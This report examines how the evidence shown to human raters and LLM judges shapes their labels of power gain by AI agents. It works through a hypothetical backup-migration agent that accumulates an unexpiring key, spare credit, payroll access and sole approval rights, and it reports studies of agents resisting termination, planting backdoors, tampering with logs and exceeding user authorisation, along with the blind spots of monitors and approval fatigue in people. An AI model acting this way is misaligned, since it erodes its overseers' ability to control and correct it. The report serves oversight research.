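# What human raters are shown when they judge whether an AI agent's actions gain power

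## Power labels, and why they depend on what the rater sees

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, browsing websites, sending messages and spending money. Researchers who want to know whether an agent made itself more powerful during a task need someone to judge its actions. This judgement is a power label, and in its simplest form it is either "power gain" or "harmless". The label can come from a rater, meaning a person who labels an agent's behaviour, or from an LLM judge, a language model that does the labelling instead. Researchers usually check an LLM judge against some human labels.

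One run of an agent can fill hundreds of lines, too many to fit on a screen along with their context. The designers of a labelling interface therefore choose what raters see, and the labels depend on that choice. The interface may show a single action, the whole run, a summary of what changed in the world, a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, or a running record of what the agent holds.

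Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through money, access, control over decisions or influence on people. A power gain is an increase in an agent's power between two points in time, whether or not anyone intended it and whether or not the task required it. Power-seeking is a narrower term, which *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task requires. For example, an agent that receives a password it needs for its task gains power without seeking it.

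*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a rival definition from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who describes power-seeking as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. This may better capture what people fear, but it is hard for raters to apply. They would have to know what the designers intended and why the agent acted, and they can't determine either from a log of commands. Under the *SysAdmin* wording, raters have to know what the task required. That is still difficult, but a display can at least state the task.

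In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues had language models administer a Linux machine for ten tasks in a row. One task was to make sure that the remote-login service accepted only key-based logins. An agent that also added its own key to the root account, and so kept access for later, would count as power-seeking. The LLM judge received the system prompt, every command, the agent's reasoning for each, and any messages the experimenters had injected. Azarm and colleagues explain that the judge needed this context because an agent that installs monitoring tools on instruction behaves quite differently from one that installs them unprompted, even though the command is the same.

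The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers upheld 40 of those and overturned 11. They also checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had called benign, agreed with every label in it, and assumed that the rest were benign. If 1% of the benign labels were wrong, there would be about 27 more cases, raising the count from 40 to about 67.

Such labels can be used to report how often agents seek power, or to train a model to recognise power. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that such a model might pick out systems that are attaining more power than they need, penalise an agent for seeking power, or predict what kinds of power a task will require, and how much, before the task begins. Because raters can judge only what they see, a model trained on their labels also learns their blind spots.

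### An agent moves the backups

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its backups to a new storage provider. The agent takes 60 steps. A step is one action together with its immediate result, and the ordered record of all 60 is the trajectory. In most steps the agent just copies files and checks the copies, but these seven matter.

| Step | What the agent does | How it stands to the task |
|---|---|---|
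| 8 | Creates a service account (a login for software rather than for a person) | Needed |
| 12 | Creates a temporary account | Gone by the end: see step 57 |
| 15 | Gives the service account read access to payroll | Not needed |
| 22 | Buys $4,800 of storage credit | $400 was needed |
| 31 | Creates an access key that never expires | A key valid for 24 hours would have sufficed |
| 44 | Becomes sole approver of changes to the backups | An administrator consents |
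| 57 | Deletes the temporary account | Undoes step 12 |

Meanwhile, a colleague at the company adds two users to the system for reasons unrelated to the agent.

No step here would alarm anyone on its own. People overbuy storage and create permanent keys for convenience, and the administrator said yes. But by the end, the agent has a key that still opens the backups after the job is over, $4,400 of spare credit, and access to the payroll. Nobody can change how the backups work without its approval, and if the company lost its data, the agent could block the recovery.

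Step 8 is a power gain but not power-seeking, because the move could not happen without the account. Step 22 leaves an excess of $4,400, which is what the agent holds minus what the task required at that point. Step 44 is harder to label because the agent took control over a decision openly and with permission, but permission does not show that the move required that control. One careful rater could call the step power-seeking and another could call it an authorised change of duties, and they would be disagreeing more about what the task required than about the agent.

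### Formulas, and the case for asking people

Raters would not be needed if a formula could compute an agent's power from its logs, and formulas for power do exist. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many goals that person can freely choose to reach, and how reliably, given what the person knows, how well the person reasons and how others behave. Their formula is about humans because they want AI systems to increase human power, but the idea carries over to agents. They take the probability of reaching each possible goal, raise it to an exponent above one, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. Somebody who can choose between two goals and be certain of getting either has one bit of power, and somebody with eight such goals has three bits. Unreliable options count for less.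 With an exponent of 2, a choice between two coin tosses, which puts four outcomes within reach at even odds, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the person has zero bits of power. Heitzig and Potham say they are not trying to capture every subtle aspect of human power.

An older measure, called empowerment, is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows that this measure can give badly wrong results. An agent with a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses has two options, to press it or not, so the button counts for only one bit. An agent whose every move is written down by a bystander gets the maximum score, though nothing important may follow. For the wider problem of unwanted side effects, the paper suggests that one might "learn (rather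 than define)" the measure by training across many tasks. It does not propose human labels for power, but such labels rest on the similar idea that people can recognize that cutting electricity to a million houses matters before anyone has written down why.

Newer estimates are better but still give some odd results. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, compute a version of empowerment from text logs without human labels. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could reach a shop's administration panel. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones (the negative value comes from the approximation). The measure therefore rose with a real gain in access, but it also rose when a model left the test server for outside websites, as it did in 40% of its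 runs on one set of tasks, and when small models produced a variety of invalid tool calls. Song and colleagues add that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over the beliefs and decisions of others. In the backup case, it could therefore miss much of step 44, where the agent's authority depends on an administrator's consent.

Human judgement cannot settle every comparison of power, however. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises power-seeking in decision theory and concludes that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires substantive information about its final goals. For example, whether read access to payroll is more power than $4,400 of credit depends on what one wants to do. Raters asked to compare the two will presumably each assume a different goal. If Tarsney is right, some disputes between raters have no correct answer, and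 no display will settle them. This limits the labels as much as the formulas. Still, most of the cases that raters face are not like this. A permanent key opens everything that a 24-hour key opens, for longer, so raters can tell that it gives more power without knowing the agent's goals.

### The parts of an annotation interface

In this report, "the display" means everything the interface shows the rater about the agent's behaviour during labelling. The interface around the display has a few standard parts, all of which are in Potato, an annotation tool that research teams configure for their own projects.

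The evidence panel shows the task description, a small table of facts such as the number of steps and the cost, and a record of the run, with each step split into the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. The rater then answers a question, such as whether the agent completed the task. The response scale determines the possible answers. It may be three buttons for success, partial success and failure, a five-point scale of efficiency, a checklist of errors, or a highlighter for marking text. Navigation controls let the rater move through the run. Potato's *Web Agent Annotation* describes a viewer with a strip of thumbnails alongside the screenshots and keys for moving to the previous or next step.

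The sample questions in Potato's guides are mostly about success, efficiency, safety and errors, so a team that studies power has to write its own. The closest existing option labels single steps as "correct", "incorrect" or "unnecessary", and calling a step "unnecessary" is similar to judging it excessive.

Some of the most consequential choices about what a rater sees are switches in a settings file. In Potato, one line shows or hides the agent's reasoning, and another does the same for the observations. If the reasoning is hidden, the rater sees the same clicks without the agent's explanation of them. *SysAdmin* includes a case where this could affect the label. Its judge flagged some behaviour by Gemini 2.5 Pro that Azarm and colleagues later attributed to hallucination. The model had started on the next job in the queue, and its recorded thoughts treat this as routine. Without those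 thoughts, the same commands look more like an agent extending its own remit. But researchers don't know how far a model's stated reasoning reflects what drives it, so a rater who sees the reasoning may also excuse too much.

Designers can also control how people read. The interface for *CIG* (2026), a study of how much each turn in a debate adds to what came before, shows a summary of the earlier discussion on the left and the new utterance on the right. It locks the rating buttons for the first 60 seconds so that raters read before they score. Designers also choose how much behaviour each label covers. *Annotrace* (2026), another tool for labelling agent runs, attaches labels to individual steps, with questions that users can edit. *Annotrace* gives the example of a flawed run that happens to end in the right answer, which a single label for the whole run would mark as a success.

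The best measurements of how much all this changes the labels come from judgements unrelated to power. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, which an earlier team had collected with five versions of one instrument. The share of tweets that raters marked as offensive or hateful varied across versions with a standard deviation of roughly three percentage points. Language models were more sensitive, with a standard deviation of between five and six points across 12 task designs. Showing them tweets in batches of six instead of one at a time lowered the share marked offensive by 5.9 points on average.

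A three-point shift is larger than the entire rate of power-seeking that the *SysAdmin* judge flagged, though a rare label may well shift less than a common one. Teams that report such rates can't detect this problem by rerunning their own setup. When Reiter and colleagues reran a model with the same design, they got nearly the same labels (median agreement of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When they changed the design, agreement fell to 0.76. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of why annotators disagree, reports that human labels also shift with the order of items, fatigue and the fineness of the scale.

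### The least error a display allows

The evidence stayed the same in those experiments, but a power display usually changes it. In that case, one can work out how much damage the display must do.

Write τ for a trajectory and D for a display. The display turns the trajectory into what the rater sees, d = D(τ). If two trajectories look the same under D, the rater has nothing to tell them apart by, and any consistent rule must give them the same label. Now let P(gain | d) be the share of the trajectories looking like d that contain a real power gain. A rater who labels d "power gain" is wrong with probability 1 − P(gain | d). A rater who labels it "harmless" is wrong with probability P(gain | d). The best anyone can do is to pick the label with the smaller error each time. Weight that by how often each d comes up, and the result is

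least possible error = Σ_d P(d) × min( P(gain | d), 1 − P(gain | d) )

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. No amount of training, pay or attention gets a rater below it, because it depends on the display, not the rater.

For example, suppose raters see 1,000 steps that all read "create an access key". In 30 of them the agent kept the key for later use, and in the other 970 it discarded the key when the work was done. P(gain | d) is 0.03, so the best label for all 1,000 is "harmless". Raters who use it are 97% accurate, the highest accuracy possible with this display, but they miss all 30 power gains. A miss here means a real power gain labelled harmless, and a false alarm means a harmless case labelled as a power gain.

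A team that considers a miss worse than a false alarm can tell its raters to flag every key. This is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than about 32 false alarms (970 divided by 30), and the team then has to sort through 970 false alarms.

Adding evidence is a better solution. Suppose the display also states whether the key still works at the end of the run, and 50 keys do, including the 30 that the agent kept and 20 that are due to expire within minutes. The best rule now flags those 50 and passes the other 950, so its only errors are 20 false alarms. The lowest possible error rate falls only from 3% to 2%, but the number of misses falls from 30 to zero. When power gains are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether raters catch them.

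Adding detail to a display can lower the bound but can't raise it, since an ideal rater can ignore the extra detail. Replacing one display with another, such as a full record with a summary, can raise it. So it would seem that designers should show raters everything.

But real raters also make mistakes with the evidence they see, and they make more when they have more to read. Their total error is the bound plus these mistakes. In the example, the extra line lowered the bound by one percentage point, so one additional mistake per hundred cases would cancel the gain. Reading one more line won't cause that many mistakes, but reading sixty steps might. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who judged whether agents had worked correctly missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long records. Summaries of groups of steps reduced the reading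 but could hide the errors.

Labels from long records support this, though again for failures rather than power. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 graduate students in computer science read complete histories of failed runs and find the step where the failure began. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. If each run has one true answer, at least one of the two students was wrong in nearly 60% of pairs, so the average error rate was at least about 30%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gave its annotators a training round and required evidence for every error they marked, but their agreement on which steps were errors was still only moderate, at 0.538. Neither study gave its raters a shorter version for comparison, so some of the difficulty may come from the question rather than the length. I expect power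 to be no easier to label, because the rater must also work out what the task required.

 Power is unlikely to be any easier, given that the rater must also work out what the task required.

Better design can reduce some of this human error. *AgentGUI* (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done in its runs, and accuracy rose from 80% with an existing dashboard to 93% with a redesigned one. The sample was small, and the participants were looking up facts, which is simpler than judging power.

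In the backup case, a rater who is shown only step 31 sees an agent create an access key. If most such keys are harmless, the rater can reasonably label this one harmless, but the label is wrong. A rater who sees all 60 steps has the evidence to connect the key with the storage credit and the approval rights, if they still remember the key at step 44.

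## Judging one action at a time

In the smallest display, the rater sees a single step, with the task, the action, its immediate result and a question such as "Did this action increase the agent's power, and by how much?" For step 22 of the backup run, the rater would see the instruction to move the backups, the purchase of $4,800 in storage credit and the provider's receipt. After the rater answers, the interface shows another step, which may come from a different run.

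Designers have to decide how much context to show with the action. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label what agents were doing at each step, given the eight preceding steps as background. At step 44 of the backup run, a window of that size would start at step 36, so it would leave out the payroll access, the storage credit and the permanent key.

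Even the result of an action can be missing from what the judge sees. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tests how well language models judge agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the judges see only screenshots. One agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB, but the judge could not confirm it because the file size did not appear on the screen. Many changes to permissions don't appear on the screen either.

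### Scene labels in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games, contains labels for power at this level of detail. The agent reads a scene, picks one of several actions and moves on to the next scene. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the labels cover four sources of power: physical energy (in watts), money, influence on the well-being of others in the game, and social influence, meaning effects on the social status of the agent or others. To get an agent's power, one adds up the scores over a playthrough and averages the totals over k playthroughs:

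Power(π) = (1/k) × Σ_i [ E_energy(τ_i) + E_money(τ_i) + E_well-being(τ_i) + E_influence(τ_i) ]

where E_u(τ) = Σ_t I_u(c_t)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, τ_i is its i-th playthrough, c_t is the t-th scene of a playthrough, and I_u(c_t) is that scene's score for power of kind u. Suppose an agent plays twice. In one playthrough its scenes earn 3 points for money and 2 for social influence, and in the other they earn 1 point for physical energy. Its power is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

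This sum makes sense only under strong assumptions, such as that a point of money is worth as much as a point of social influence. If Tarsney is right about comparisons of power, there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other without knowing what the agent wants. Mujtaba and colleagues partly avoid the problem by also reporting each kind of power separately, relative to the score of an agent that chooses at random.

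Raters also have to record losses as carefully as gains. If they give one point for the temporary account at step 12 but don't subtract it when the agent deletes the account at step 57, the total includes power that the agent no longer has. Averaging over playthroughs also loses information. An agent that gains 10 points in each of ten playthroughs gets the same score as one that gains 100 points in one playthrough and nothing in the other nine, though most people would worry more about the single large gain.

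The four kinds of power, which are energy, money, well-being and status, also suit stories better than computer systems. None of them covers a permanent access key, for example, so a team that labels software agents would probably want a separate score for access.

### What these labels are good for

A label on a single step shows where the gain happened. Anyone who doubts the label for step 22 can look at the receipt. Each judgement is also quick because the rater reads one step instead of sixty, but labelling the whole backup run would take sixty judgements. Zhao and colleagues had 947,383 steps to label, so they used a language model. The *CUARewardBench* team used human annotators and kept the work manageable by choosing runs of fewer than 25 steps and labelling only the most important steps.

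Raters can recognize some power gains from just the request and a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

Labels on single actions can also guide an agent directly, because they apply at the points where it makes its choices. Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned small classifiers on labelled pairs of scene and action, one classifier for each kind of behaviour, and used them to adjust the choices of a game-playing agent. The probability of each action became

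π(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_label(a)

where P_game comes from an agent that learned only to score points, P_label favours actions that the classifier rates as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. Mujtaba and colleagues tested this on ten games, steering against one kind of behaviour at a time. With random play set at 100, the original agent had a power score of 164. The average fell to 96 at α = 0.5 and to 88 at α = 1. The agent's game points also fell, from 29.7 to 15.6 and then to 11.9, which is about what random play earns.

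So the labels can steer an agent, with a trade-off. But Mujtaba and colleagues measured the drop in power with the same kind of scene label they had used to train the classifiers. If an agent gained power through a combination of scenes that each scored zero, neither the classifiers nor the final score would reflect it. Mujtaba and colleagues also discarded records on which crowdworkers had not reached a consensus, so the classifiers learned from the clearer cases. That rule could easily remove step 44 from the backup run.

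### Power that no single step contains

Adding up the scores also works only if no step affects how much another should score. Steps 15, 31 and 44 of the backup run break this condition. Suppose the permanent key gives access to the service account, the agent has no other way to log in after the job ends, and any change to the service account or its key needs the backup approver's consent. The question is then whether the agent has gained access to payroll that the company can't withdraw without the agent's agreement.

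| Steps the agent has taken | Can it read payroll after the job? | Can the company stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | No | Nothing to stop |
| 15 and 31 (payroll access, permanent key) | Yes | Yes, by cancelling the key |
| 15 and 44 (payroll access, sole approver) | No, it can't log in | Nothing to stop |
| 31 and 44 (permanent key, sole approver) | No, the account can't open payroll | Nothing to stop |
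| All three | Yes | No |

Each of the three steps scores zero on this question, and so does each pair, but all three together give the agent lasting access that the company cannot end. Raters could score every step correctly and the total would still be wrong. Showing them combinations of steps would not help much, because 60 steps make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three.

The step labels add up to the agent's power gain over the run if each label is the agent's power after the step minus its power before it. In the sum, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the agent's power at the end minus its power at the start. Step 44 would get all the credit for the payroll access, because it completes the set. (If the agent had become sole approver before it made the key, the key would get the credit.) But to give step 44 that score, a rater has to know about steps 15 and 31, which a display of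 one action leaves out.

Influence on people is a form of power, and in ordinary conversations it could also build up through replies that each seem harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one group of conversations, users kept coming back to ask what to say next, and over 50 to 100 or more exchanges Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait. A rater who saw one of these replies might see only an assistant helping to write a text message. Sharma and colleagues measured the risk to users' own judgement, not the power of the AI system.

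### The same action with and without permission

Azarm and colleagues gave their judge the context of each action because the same command can be authorised in one run and unprompted in another. Raters who judge one action at a time therefore need to see at least some of that context.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of how much context to give an LLM judge that reviews actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. The judge that saw only the actions let the fewest dangerous ones through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore added the users' messages. When it also added the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, the judge did worse on a test set of cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and is less likely to let the agent's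 account of itself influence the decision.

A judge that sees the user's request can still misjudge how much it permits. The final version still let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small and comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the judge was looking for dangerous actions, not power gains. However, step 44 poses the same difficulty of deciding how much a request permits.

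### Actions that matter only later

A spare login has no effect until an agent uses it. A rater who judges only the step that creates the login will probably call it idle, even if the agent uses it 40 steps later.

*CUARewardBench* addresses the same problem for task success. It counts an action as correct if it makes the run more likely to succeed and incorrect if it makes success less likely. Its annotators labelled 139 successful and 133 failed runs, along with 182 correct and 164 incorrect actions. They included incorrect actions from successful runs and correct actions from failed ones, because a run can recover from a mistake or fail despite a good action. The totals don't show how often this happens, but the possibility makes it unsafe to infer a step's label from how the run ended. The same should hold for power, since the backup agent's temporary account was a power gain at step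 12 even though it was gone by the end of the run.

The annotators also looked for bad actions that seem reasonable when the agent takes them. The team largely left out actions that neither helped nor hurt, because these were harder to identify reliably and did less harm. That was sensible for measuring success, but a team that studies power can't do the same, because raters of power-seeking have to find unneeded permissions. For example, read access to payroll neither helps nor hurts an agent's transfer of backups.

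*CUARewardBench* argues that judges who see a run only up to the current step are easily misled by bad actions that look fine in isolation. Its best judge, the model GLM-4.5V, caught 44.5% of bad actions with that display and 67.7% when it saw the complete run. But the share of good actions it recognised fell from 89.0% to 66.1%, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Four of the six models tested with both displays caught a smaller share of bad actions when they saw the complete run. The judges' instructions also differed between the displays, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing later steps.

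### How far two labellers agree about a step

If one step were easy to judge, two labellers would usually give it the same label. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of "yes" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

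Zhao and colleagues compared one person's labels with one language model's on 56 steps from 8 runs. The labels described what the agent was doing, such as planning, retrieving information or executing a command, and did not concern power. Agreement (kappa) was 0.30 across all decisions. Of the nine categories that occurred, six had a kappa between 0.11 and 0.43, and the other three were at zero or below, with the lowest at −0.16.

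The published counts let us calculate the raw agreement behind two of these figures. The person marked 41 of the 56 steps as executing something and the model marked 34. They agreed on 37 steps, or 66%, where chance alone would give 55%, so kappa is 0.25. For evaluating results, the person marked 7 steps and the model marked 9, and a kappa of −0.16 implies that they never marked the same step. They still agreed on 40 steps, or 71%, because both usually answered "no", so raw agreement was higher here than for executing. When power gains are rare, raw agreement can therefore mislead in the same way as overall accuracy.

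With one person and one model, there is no way to tell whose labels were better, and 56 steps are few.

### Judgements made on the spot

Coding agents that ask for permission show many people one command at a time, which the user approves or rejects. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code in an earlier account and 97% in its August 2026 figures. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

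In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic judge the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People whose only job is to label actions may also do better than people who want to get on with their coding. But a question that is quick to answer can still be hard to answer correctly, and a rater who has approved fifty harmless steps may not look closely at the next. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that people engage more when they see several actions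 together. They may also reject plans because of taste, so this is weak evidence that they notice more danger.

On-the-spot judgements also miss harm that is not yet apparent. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They had an LLM judge grade the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the judge's grades were within one level. This is a loose test, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

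For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't prove that users liked the distortion itself, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 artificial prompts to test a preference model, which predicts the replies that people will favour. Choosing replies by the model's scores didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

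Among conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, ratings differed by the kind of harm. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values or made judgements that did not fit those values, and many of these conversations included expressions of regret. Users who had taken on false beliefs gave above-average ratings; someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to mark the conversation down for it.

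## Judging the whole trajectory

If single steps leave out too much, researchers can show raters the whole run. Raters then see the task, the agent's starting permissions, every action and its result, any messages from people, and sometimes the agent's stated reasoning. For the backup run, they see all 60 steps. Each rater gives the run one label, or one label for each kind of power, and may also point to the steps that justify it.

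The question has to specify when to assess an agent's power, because that power can rise and fall during a run. For example, the backup agent's temporary account exists only from step 12 to step 57. The account doesn't matter if raters are asked whether the agent finished with more power than it started with, but it may matter if they are asked whether the agent ever held more than it needed.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave half marks in such cases. Its raters read runs of agents operating computers and phones, mainly to judge whether the agent had completed its task. They also scored each successful run for whether the agent had kept to what the user wanted. A minor stray action that the agent had undone by the end lowered the score from 1 to 0.5, and a clear violation with a lasting effect lowered it to 0. On this scale, a temporary account that the move didn't need would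 get 0.5 and the payroll access would get 0. This score is close to a label for excess, but failed runs didn't get one. A team that labels power needs to score failed runs too, because an agent could botch the move and still keep its access to payroll.

### Order, reversals and consent

A rater who reads all 60 steps can see that the payroll access, the permanent key and the approval rights together give the agent access that the company can't withdraw on its own. The rater can also mark which steps prepared the gain and which one completed it. Similarly, in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students read complete runs of computer-using agents and marked the step that caused each failure and the first step where the failure became visible. In the backup run, the equivalent marks might be step 15, where the payroll access begins, and step 44, where the company can no longer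 end it.

When two of these students judged whether the same agent had completed its task, they agreed well, with a kappa between 0.77 and 0.88 for the three agents checked. Finding the decisive step seems harder, since pairs of readers in *LongRCA Bench* chose the same step only 40% of the time. Similarly, in *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time for how the agent had gone wrong. Raters of power might likewise agree that the agent gained control over the payroll but disagree about which act was responsible.

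The full record also shows whether an agent reversed what it did. Two runs in the *AgentGUI* user study had the same task, improving a prompt for answering medical questions. Both agents began writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. One left them there, against its instructions, while the other noticed what it was doing and rewrote the prompt. A rater who saw only the step where the answers were added would have no grounds for judging the two agents differently.

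Consent also depends on the order of events. The administrator's approval at step 44 authorises the change only if the agent asked before making it. Otherwise, the administrator merely accepted something already done. Consent depends on what the administrator knew, too. Someone who agrees to make the agent the sole approver may not realise that it created a permanent key 13 steps earlier. Only a rater who sees the whole run can check whether the agent mentioned the key.

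### Five kinds of power-seeking in SysAdmin

Most studies of whole runs assess success or safety, but *SysAdmin* assesses power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues gave seven models the same ten tasks under four versions of the instructions, and repeated this ten times, for a total of 2,800 task attempts. One version included a threat to terminate the model if its pass rate fell below 70%, another included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, a third included both, and the fourth included neither.

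The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for five kinds of power-seeking.

| Kind | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, creating ways to persist | 0.34% |
| Increasing autonomy | Taking unneeded privileges, building a backdoor | 0.27% |
| Resource acquisition | Hoarding resources, collecting unneeded data | 0.87% |
| Environment modification | Making unauthorised changes, reinterpreting the task to justify access | 2.38% |
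| Strategic concealment | Disguising commands, tampering with logs | 0.25% |

The score for environment modification is higher than the overall flag rate of 1.8%, probably because the table averages graded scores, so minor incidents raise the score without producing a flag. A flag rate for one kind could not exceed the overall rate if any of the five kinds counts as power-seeking. The split between the kinds also depends on a rule that each incident counts only once. When Gemini 2.5 Pro installed two tools for a project that nobody had requested, the judge counted this as environment modification and not as resource acquisition, because the tools served the larger project.

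Environment modification is also the kind least clearly connected to power. An agent that starts an unrequested job has exceeded its task, but it may not be able to do anything new afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a power-seeking rate of 5.6% in the corrected figures, while no other model exceeded 1.6%. Gemini accounts for more than half of the power-seeking the study reports. Azarm and colleagues say that its rate would have been lower if they had counted hallucination separately.

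The overall rate also depends on what Azarm and colleagues excluded. During some runs they sent the agent a security alert ordering it to abandon its task, with a verification code that the system prompt had listed at the start. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of the alerts. The judge recorded these refusals as "resistance to goal modification", outside the power-seeking score, even though the study's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Separating them is defensible, because the models' stated reason for refusing was that the alerts looked forged. But 1.8% is not the rate at which these models resisted control. A rater also needs to see the whole run to judge a refusal, because only the system prompt at the start shows that the alert's code is genuine.

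Azarm and colleagues also revised the judge's instructions, because early versions flagged too much, until the judge passed unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. The judge therefore compares actions with what administrators usually do instead of what the task required. Many administrators create permanent keys out of habit, so a judge with these instructions might pass step 31 of the backup run even though a 24-hour key would have been enough. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work count such cases to get an upper bound.

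The results give little reason to think that threats made models seek power. There were 7 flags when the instructions included only the threat, 15 with only the warning, 15 with both, and 14 with neither, too few to support a comparison. Task length had a clearer effect. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. An agent has more opportunities to overreach in a long task, but there is also more for the judge to misread, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that hallucination may explain the pattern for Gemini.

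### The tasks that the judge passed

To turn the judge's flags into an estimate of the true rate, Azarm and colleagues used a standard correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the estimated true rate and p is the share of tasks that the judge flagged. The specificity, q₀, is the share of benign tasks that the judge passed, and the sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real power-seeking that it flagged. With 11 false alarms among 2,760 benign tasks, q₀ is 0.996. Azarm and colleagues set q₁ to 1, which assumes that the judge missed no real power-seeking, so the formula corrects only for false alarms. It gives 1.43%, which is the 40 confirmed cases divided by all 2,800 tasks.

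That perfect sensitivity depends on the assumption that all the unflagged tasks were benign, an assumption Azarm and colleagues list among the study's limitations. Two graduate researchers in AI safety labelled the 51 flagged tasks and 51 randomly chosen unflagged ones. They then sampled more unflagged tasks, but the paper doesn't give the number.

If a share m of the unflagged tasks contained power-seeking, the probability that the first 51 were all clean would be about (1 − m)^51, which falls to 5% when m is 5.7%. At the 95% confidence level, the judge could therefore have missed as many as 157 cases. In that case, it would have caught 40 of 197, or 20%, and the true rate of power-seeking would be 7% instead of 1.4%.

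This is the worst case that the sample allows, and the later checks make it less likely. But the result was also fragile, because each of the 51 tasks stood for about 54 others, so a single miss among them would have implied more missed cases than confirmed ones. The researchers would have had to check about 200 unflagged tasks and find no misses just to rule out a total of 40, which would put the sensitivity at 50%.

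Without the assumption about the other tasks, the specificity computed from the first 102 labelled tasks alone is 51/62, or 0.82, and the formula gives a power-seeking rate of −19%. This happens because half of the labelled tasks were flagged, compared with under 2% of the full set, so false alarms are heavily over-represented. Anyone who uses the correction with such a sample has to reweight the sample first.

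Azarm and colleagues also tested the judge on runs it should flag. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human evaluators agreed. The judge can therefore recognise blatant cases, but these were unusually easy because it could read the instructions to seek power in the system prompt, a clue it would not have if an agent quietly kept a spare login.

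Even with a larger sample, the human labellers and the judge would both miss any power gain that the record left out, because they read the same record. Agreement between them therefore shows how well the judge reads the record, but not whether the record contains enough information. Suppose the backup agent's service account belonged to a group that someone later gave access to customer data. If the record never mentioned the group, the judge and the humans would wrongly agree that the account was harmless.

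### Whether to show the agent's reasoning

A power gain doesn't require intent, so a rater can label it without knowing why the agent acted. The permanent key gives the agent the same access whether the agent planned to keep it or forgot to set an expiry date. The agent's reasoning helps a team distinguish confusion from strategy, for example before deciding whether to retrain a model or rewrite its instructions.

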